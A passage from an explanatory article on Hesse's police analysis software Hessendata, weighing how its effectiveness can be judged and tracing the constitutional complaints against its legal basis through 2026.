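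A single case also cannot show how often the software helps. In the same reply, Beuth cited the murder of Walter Lübcke, the head of the Kassel regional administration, and the attack in Hanau as reasons the police needed modern technology. Both crimes took place in Hesse, in 2019 and 2020, when the police had been using Hessendata for about two years or more. This does not prove that the software failed, since it can only find connections in data that the police hold. But judging its value from the attacks it helped to prevent would also require examining the ones it did not, and asking which arrests the police would have made anyway.

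### The constitutional complaints

On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the 2019 complaint and held Section 25a and a similar provision in Hamburg partly unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the seriousness of the intrusion depends on how far the legislature limits the data and the methods of analysis. Hesse's amended version came into force on 12 July 2023. On 21 June 2024, Singelnstein filed a new complaint, arguing that the amended version still sets no effective limits on the data or the methods and leaves too much to administrative rules. In December 2024, Hesse lifted restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence in the analysis. The new case was still before the court in March 2026, when Kurz and colleagues submitted their statement.
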